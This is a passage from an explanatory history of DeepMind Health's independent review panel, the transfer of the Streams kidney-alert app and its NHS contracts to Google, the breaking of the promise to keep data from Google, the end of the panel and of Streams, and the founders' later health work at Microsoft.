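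For the clinical reviews, the panel asked the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for specialist doctors, to suggest reviewers. Andrew Lewington, a kidney consultant in Leeds, assessed Streams, and other specialists reviewed the retinal and radiotherapy projects. They all saw potential in the technology but found problems with definitions and benchmarks in every project. They also thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new way of working. An early alert is only one step in treating acute kidney injury, and removing a delay there may expose another later in treatment.

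DeepMind responded by meeting many of the colleges and setting up a health advisory board, which included Sir David Nicholson, a former NHS chief executive. The panel never judged whether Streams improved patients' outcomes. In 2018 it called the preliminary data promising but would not comment formally until the peer-reviewed evaluation was published. Waiting was wise, since the evaluation found no effect on kidney recovery.

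Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy, reviewed how easily staff could use the Streams app. It recommended testing the app with the least able user in the worst environment, warning staff when the phone lost its signal, and making clear who was responsible for responding to an alert. It also found that clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves. DeepMind acted on much of this. By June 2018 it had developed an alert for lost signal and replaced a yes/no button labelled "Will you see this person", which the experts thought ambiguous, with three options. It left hospitals to deal with the glove problem and infection control.

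DeepMind gave weaker answers to other concerns. Streams recorded how quickly staff responded to alerts, and the panel wanted DeepMind to consider what would happen if managers used these records to measure performance or lawyers used them in court. DeepMind replied that it had not designed the app for performance management and could supply the logs in a legal case, but neither point would stop a manager from using the logs to measure performance.

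The panel had also warned that staff elsewhere might see Streams as something "parachuted in". An average district hospital was very unlikely to have a dedicated kidney team like the Royal Free's. DeepMind accepted this and said hospitals would organise their responses differently. But Yeovil, one of the next hospitals to adopt Streams, was already at the forefront of new technology and did not use the alerts. The panel urged DeepMind to work with less enthusiastic hospitals too.

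### Patients, the public and Google

In 2016 DeepMind asked Rosamund Snow, patient editor of the *BMJ*, how it should work with patients. She drew up six principles, including that patients should inform a project from the earliest design stage and that the company should value and pay them equally with other contributors. After her sudden death, the panel commissioned a further review from Simon Denegri, national director for patients and the public at the National Institute for Health Research.

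The panel was impressed by DeepMind's work with patients but found its work with the wider public less coherent. It was particularly concerned about the belief that Google could see the records. DeepMind had repeatedly denied this in the media, but the denials had not dispelled the belief. The panel asked for an urgent public engagement strategy.

DeepMind then held interviews, workshops and a day-long summit, and set up an online user group of over 50 patients and carers. The panel said in 2018 that this area of the unit's work had changed more than any other. But it still found no cohesive plan, and some members of the user group were unsure of their role. The group also lacked ethnic and social diversity. DeepMind paid participants in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the panel thought disadvantaged the poorest. The panel also found the gap in communication about Google as conspicuous as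 it had been a year earlier.

### The twelve principles

In its first review, the panel had mostly reacted to events. For the second, it wrote 12 principles that it could apply every year and that set a higher standard than legal compliance. The panel intended these principles for any health technology company, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them.

Four of the principles are about patients and their data. People and organisations that supply data should benefit from what the company learns, and the company should listen to patients, practitioners and the public, protect privacy and keep data secure. Two deal with the product, which should make it easy for staff to do the right thing and should come with evidence that it works. Four cover the company's conduct in the market. It should obey the letter and spirit of the law, including on tax, be transparent about its work and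 contracts, encourage competition, and not make excessive profits from the public sector. The last two are that it should be a model employer and let staff raise concerns without fear.

The panel asked DeepMind to assess itself against each one and printed the answers, some of which were useful. DeepMind listed free or discounted products, payments, a share of revenue and improved datasets as ways of returning benefit to those who supply data. King had given MPs an example in January, saying that Moorfields would get any eventual product free, for a set number of years or permanently.

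In other answers, DeepMind avoided the awkward questions. It described its legal and compliance teams but not its taxes. It promised hospitals a "fair fee" but did not commit to open-book contracts, in which the customer can see the supplier's costs. The panel did not grade the answers, and no chapter of its report examined the two principles about staff.

### The business model and the owner

Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* reported that DeepMind's published contracts showed it had done its NHS work largely for free. The panel wanted to know how the company would eventually make money. DeepMind might use its British experience to earn revenue abroad or promote other Google services such as cloud storage, or it might not intend to make money at all. The panel saw no sign that DeepMind planned to sell data or use it for advertising, but warned that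 people would suspect a hidden agenda if the company did not explain itself.

The panel also worried about monopoly, because a hospital that came to depend on Streams might be unable to leave when the price went up. DeepMind's main safeguard was an open standard called FHIR, which lets health software from different suppliers exchange data. It also planned to build many of Streams' features as modules that a hospital could easily swap. The panel welcomed both, but Huppert told Bloomberg that the NHS still needed to know the pricing model as soon as possible, so that it did not get locked into something it could not afford. He also feared that Alphabet would push DeepMind to use its access to data for monopolistic profits, according to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Open standards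 make it easier for a hospital to change supplier, but they do not prevent Alphabet from putting that pressure on DeepMind.

The panel made three recommendations on all this. DeepMind Health should:

- be transparent about its business model;
- specify how it would work with the rest of Alphabet, and what data it could ever transfer there;
- look for ways to make its public commitments reliable, even where they were not legally binding, if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

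The second recommendation arose partly from a promise on DeepMind's website that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. A spokeswoman gave Digital Health News a similar assurance in July 2017 (*DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). Yet the mammography project was to use Google's cloud. The panel did not object to the cloud, which it considered highly secure, but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

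The third was the most important. Contracts with hospitals limited what DeepMind could do with patient data, but much of what the panel admired was voluntary. The panel itself was also voluntary, and a new chief executive could drop it. Huppert told Bloomberg that Suleyman had given assurances about independence from Google on data sharing, and that DeepMind needed to make these binding and public in case he left.

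In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, published the same day, King (2018) wrote that DeepMind was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. On data, he pointed to the contracts that kept trusts in control. This answered part of the second recommendation, but he did not say what could pass to Alphabet. He did not directly answer the third recommendation. Five months later, DeepMind announced the move to Google that would also end the panel, according to Research Professional News.

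### How outsiders judged the panel

medConfidential dismissed the first report. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said the reviewers had managed not to criticise DeepMind by avoiding everything it had done wrong. The group also rejected the panel's call for a new way to test software without exposing patient data. Such methods already existed, it argued, and it pointed to one from Cerner, whose software the Royal Free used.

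medConfidential also quoted Huppert's email of July 2016, in which he said the panel believed DeepMind was willing to "remain within the law". This was rash for a reviewer to write while the ICO was still investigating and the panel's first report was a year away. medConfidential weakened its case by saying that DeepMind itself was in breach of privacy law, which the ICO had not found. But it was right that the panel had avoided the central question about the transfer.

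The press briefing in July 2017 raised doubts about how much the reviewers knew. According to Quartz, Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, but a DeepMind representative later said that she may have misspoken and that the app used none. The panel's report correctly described Streams as not using AI, so the mistake was probably a slip by one member.

A second exchange was more damaging. Huppert said his "interpretation" was that DeepMind had at first planned to use AI and had stepped back when it saw the state of NHS data. When Quartz followed up, Burbidge said the panel had not talked to DeepMind about how its plans for the Royal Free had evolved. Those plans were relevant to whether DeepMind was only a data processor, and the 2015 application for ethics approval was an obvious thing to ask about.

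Others were much warmer. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. He praised the panel's access, its budget and the lack of non-disclosure agreements, but he also wanted an open application process for members, which the 2018 rules did not provide. Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, a programme that promotes public discussion of health data, said the panel had "not been afraid to ask critical questions". The arrangement was unusual, and by 2018 the panel knew of only one similar body, the Guardian Council of the identity company Yoti. Shah's judgement conflicts less with medConfidential's than it seems to, because he was mainly commending the arrangement, while medConfidential was attacking what the panel did with its freedom.

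The reviewers wrote in their first report that they would have failed if people saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders", and they held DeepMind to a higher standard than other companies because of its links to Google. They raised concerns in every area they examined, and their warning about promises that depended on one executive was sharper than anything in the first report. But Huppert told Bloomberg in June 2018 that DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall". This was generous, since the company had yet to explain its business model or its relationship with Google.

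## The move to Google and the end of the panel

### The announcement

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel had urged DeepMind to make its separation from Google more binding, the company announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the team would stay in London under King, while DeepMind continued fundamental research in science and medicine. By then the health operation had more than 100 people, according to a *Financial Times* report reprinted by the trade association BIIA.

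The announcement gave two reasons for the move. Google had just hired David Feinberg, former head of the large American health-care group Geisinger, to lead a new health unit in California. Google also knew how to build products for a billion users, and had already used DeepMind's research in its data centres, Android batteries and text-to-speech software. The plan was to turn Streams into "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere".

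This made sense as a business decision. TechCrunch reported that hospitals were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years, and the panel had been asking how the unit would cover its costs. But the AI-powered assistant did not exist yet. Imperial College Healthcare, the second NHS trust to sign up for the app, had an agreement that did not allow the use of AI, so the plan would have required new software and, at Imperial, new terms.

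Some observers asked what the NHS would gain from a worldwide product that its staff had helped to refine. The NHS had no legal claim on it because Streams was not built on NHS intellectual property, as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* explained. The panel's first principle went further than the law, holding that those who supply the data should benefit from what a company learns, but the announcement offered the NHS no share in any worldwide success.

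Google took on DeepMind's research partnerships with hospitals as well as the Streams app. Silicon UK had reported that staff working on Streams and on clinical evaluations of algorithms would transfer, and that researchers would stay at DeepMind. But King's post on the completed move (DeepMind, 2019) listed the research with Moorfields, University College London Hospitals (UCLH) and the US Department of Veterans Affairs as work to continue "as part of Google Health".

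### Which hospitals agreed

The day after the announcement, King said the contracts had not moved to Google "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'*. The transfer took ten months, partly because the contracts and data-sharing agreements had to be renegotiated, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google*, which cited the BBC.

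On 18 September 2019, King announced that the move to Google was complete. Five of the six trusts had moved their agreements to Google, and Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported what each was doing.

| Trust | Work with DeepMind | Decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams, in use | Moved to Google; planned to extend the app to Barnet |
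| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams, in use | Moved to Google |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams, dropped after a pilot in 2018 | Moved to Google, with two years left on the contract |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Moved to Google |
| UCLH | Research on radiotherapy planning | Moved to Google |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams, under assessment | Ended its contract |

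Yeovil had signed a five-year contract in 2017. The trust said it judged new technology by whether it made care safer and more effective and fitted the way staff already worked, and that Streams was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". It did not mention privacy or Google's ownership, and it planned to stay in touch with Google Health about future products. Its decision is therefore better evidence of low demand for the app than of distrust of Google. By the time Google took over, only two of the four trusts that had signed up for Streams were using it.

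The trusts that stayed emphasised that they remained in charge. The Royal Free said it was still the data controller and would decide how Google used the records. UCLH said its research data was anonymised, that only a limited number of researchers could see it, and that the system would log and audit their access automatically.

### The promise about Google

DeepMind Health said on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The company and its partners had given similar assurances since 2016.

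On 3 May 2016, days after the scale of the Royal Free transfer became public, Fenton (2016) quoted Suleyman in *NHS shares medical records of 1.6 million patients with Google* as saying that the data would "never be linked with Google accounts or products". In another statement that year, later quoted in ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, he widened this to "accounts, products or services" and added that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google".

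Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust gave the most sweeping assurance when it announced its own deal in December 2016. In *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care*, it told patients that their data could never be combined with Google's services or accounts "under any circumstances". In July 2017, a DeepMind spokeswoman also assured Digital Health News that the data would not be "commercialised in any way".

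Suleyman did not always distinguish the two companies so sharply. When he defended the Royal Free project in 2016, he called himself and his colleagues "Googlers" and said they could use Google's secure infrastructure because they were "such a core part of Google", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind co-founder attempts to soothe privacy concerns amid NHS data-sharing controversy*.

The panel had already asked in June 2018 whether the website's wording was "a firm assurance that can be made and relied upon". King did not explain in his reply what "connected" meant.

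Critics reacted to the move within a day. Julia Powles, who co-wrote the 2017 critique of the Royal Free deal, called the move "trust demolition" because DeepMind had promised unconditionally to keep identifiable health data away from Google. Phil Booth of medConfidential told ITPro that DeepMind's staff had promised not to give Google the data, so the company's owners had transferred the staff to Google, "data included". Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College London, saw a competition problem as well as a privacy one.

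King answered that the data belonged to the hospitals and that DeepMind processed it only on their instructions. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company still would not share health data with Google after the move, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise*. The Royal Free told Digital Health on 22 November that "nothing will change without our consent". The ICO, which had ruled against the trust the year before, said it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place.

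On a narrow reading, DeepMind had promised that nobody would link a patient's hospital record to their Gmail, search history or advertising profile. There is no evidence that anyone did. The contracts also covered this, since they allowed DeepMind, and later Google, to do only what the hospitals instructed. Powles told the *Financial Times* that the promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up", which is too strong for this part of the promise.

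But the wording was broader than that. After September 2019 Streams was a Google service, run by Google's staff, and the Royal Free was about to move its Streams data to Google's cloud. It is hard to see how that data was not "connected to Google services". The move to the cloud is less serious, because a hospital can rent Google's servers without giving Google any right to use the data on them. The change of operator matters more, because Suleyman had offered DeepMind's autonomy as a reason to believe the promise, and nothing binding protected that autonomy. Powles was right on this point when she told *The Guardian* it was "sleight of hand" for Google to process the records itself while still promising not to link them to its accounts, products or services.

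The hospitals did control the data, but that does not fully answer the critics. DeepMind had made its promise to patients and the public, and the hospitals could agree to the transfer without asking them. King said that hospitals would first carry out "any necessary engagement, including with patients", which left the hospitals to decide what was necessary. Imperial had given its patients the strongest version of the promise. Its list of questions and answers included "Can I opt out?", but the answer offered no way to do so and called mobile apps an "unavoidable" part of good care. A patient who read the 2016 statements would reasonably have concluded that Google would not run the app that held their records, and the promise failed on that point.

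### How the panel ended

Neither the November 2018 announcement nor King's post the following September mentioned the panel. The *Financial Times* reported that it would be wound up, citing one person close to the situation. A DeepMind spokesperson then said on the record that the panel was a governance structure "for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to be right for something that would now be part of a global effort. TechCrunch had asked whether Google would appoint its own reviewers, and got much the same statement, which didn't answer the question.

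DeepMind's reason is weak, because the Streams team was staying in London and the hospitals using the app were all in England. The panel had also prepared for growth. Huppert wrote in June that its 12 principles would serve as a framework as the business expanded "in scale, scope, and location", and the report said they should apply across the world. Google might well have needed reviewers who knew American law and hospitals, but it could have added them to the panel. Instead the panel, whose rules gave it no way to object, ended only months after taking on three new members for terms that were meant to last a year.

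Huppert, by then the former chair, told the *Financial Times* he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously, because the data remained under the hospitals' strict control "and that won't change". This is hard to reconcile with his Bloomberg interview in June, when he wanted a binding commitment to DeepMind's independence. The contracts he now relied on already existed then, and he had not thought them enough.

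In April 2019, *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that the *Toronto Star* reprinted, described disagreements over the panel's access to information, its lack of binding power and DeepMind's independence from Google. It also reported that some members had felt blindsided by the move. The newspaper did not name its sources for the disputes. Huppert, speaking on the record, disputed that access had been a problem. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* reported that Google scrapped a new AI ethics council the same month, after an outcry over its membership.

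In its 2018 recommendations, the panel showed concern about independence from Google but did not ask for the power to bind DeepMind.

The public evidence favours Huppert on access. The panel's lawyer saw unredacted contracts, and Huppert had written that the reviewers had "broad access" to the unit's work. But he may not have known what access they had in the final months, since the 2018 report was his last as chair.

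Only unnamed sources support the claim that members felt blindsided. The claim is plausible, because in June the panel was still planning to assess DeepMind against its principles every year, which suggests it did not expect to be disbanded by the end of the year. A "lessons learned" report was also planned, but there is no sign that it was ever published.

### The end of Streams

In August 2019, a month before the transfer of the contracts was complete, Suleyman announced that he was taking extended leave from DeepMind. Silicon UK reported speculation that Google had already taken over most of his responsibilities. Suleyman had personally given assurances about the unit's independence, and, as Huppert had feared, he was no longer there to keep them when the contracts moved.

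Google Health did not last long either. In August 2021 Feinberg left to run Cerner, a health records company, and Google dissolved the division (Mukherjee, 2021, *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech's quixotic health ambitions persist*). Google kept the staff and projects but spread them across the company (Fierce Healthcare, *Google says health projects will continue*). The team building a search tool for patient records went to the physician Karen DeSalvo, and other health projects joined Fitbit and Google's home devices (AHA, *Google Learns Again*). The AI group would report to Google's head of search and AI.

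The same month, Google confirmed that it would shut down Streams. Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) attributed the shutdown to the division's closure, but Google said it had decided before the reorganisation, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. Nearly all the NHS trusts had reportedly stopped using the app by then. The Royal Free was still using it and expected to continue "for the near future", although its five-year partnership was due to end that November. Google had chosen to focus on Care Studio, the record-search tool, which it was testing in American hospitals.

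Google never delivered the assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere. Streams still relied on the NHS's kidney algorithm and used no AI. The panel had worried that hospitals would become locked in to Streams, but Yeovil and Taunton gave it up without apparent difficulty, and Google itself eventually withdrew. The panel's concern about monopoly was reasonable in 2018, but the bigger risk for a hospital that liked the app was that the supplier would lose interest.

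### Suleyman and King at Microsoft

Suleyman later co-founded the AI start-up Inflection and joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of its consumer AI business, Microsoft AI. He still held that post in November 2026 (Landymore, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, 2026). King left Google for UnitedHealth Group, an American insurance and health-care company, where he ran a clinical solutions group. Suleyman then hired him to help lead a new health unit at Microsoft AI, Windows Central reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

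King's biography for the CES technology show states that Google acquired Hark and that he led the health team "at Google DeepMind". DeepMind bought Hark in 2016, when the unit was telling hospitals and patients that it operated separately from Google. The biography uses DeepMind's current name, but it also shows how little remains of the separation from Google that once mattered so much to the unit.

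At Microsoft, the two men have returned to health care, making far more use of AI. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, by King and Nori, describes a system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

In March 2026 Microsoft launched Copilot Health, a separate space within its Copilot assistant that helps people understand their test results and prepare for appointments. It can draw on records from more than 50,000 American health providers and data from 50 types of wearable device. King co-wrote the announcement, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026). In an interview with Axios, Suleyman called health "the most important application of AI, full stop" (*Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool*, 2026).

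Microsoft has again promised to keep health data apart from the rest of its business. It said it encrypts Copilot Health conversations, stores them separately from ordinary Copilot chats and will not use the health data to train its AI models. The promise about training is more precise than "never be connected" because it rules out a particular use. The service was free at launch, but Microsoft expects to charge for it eventually.
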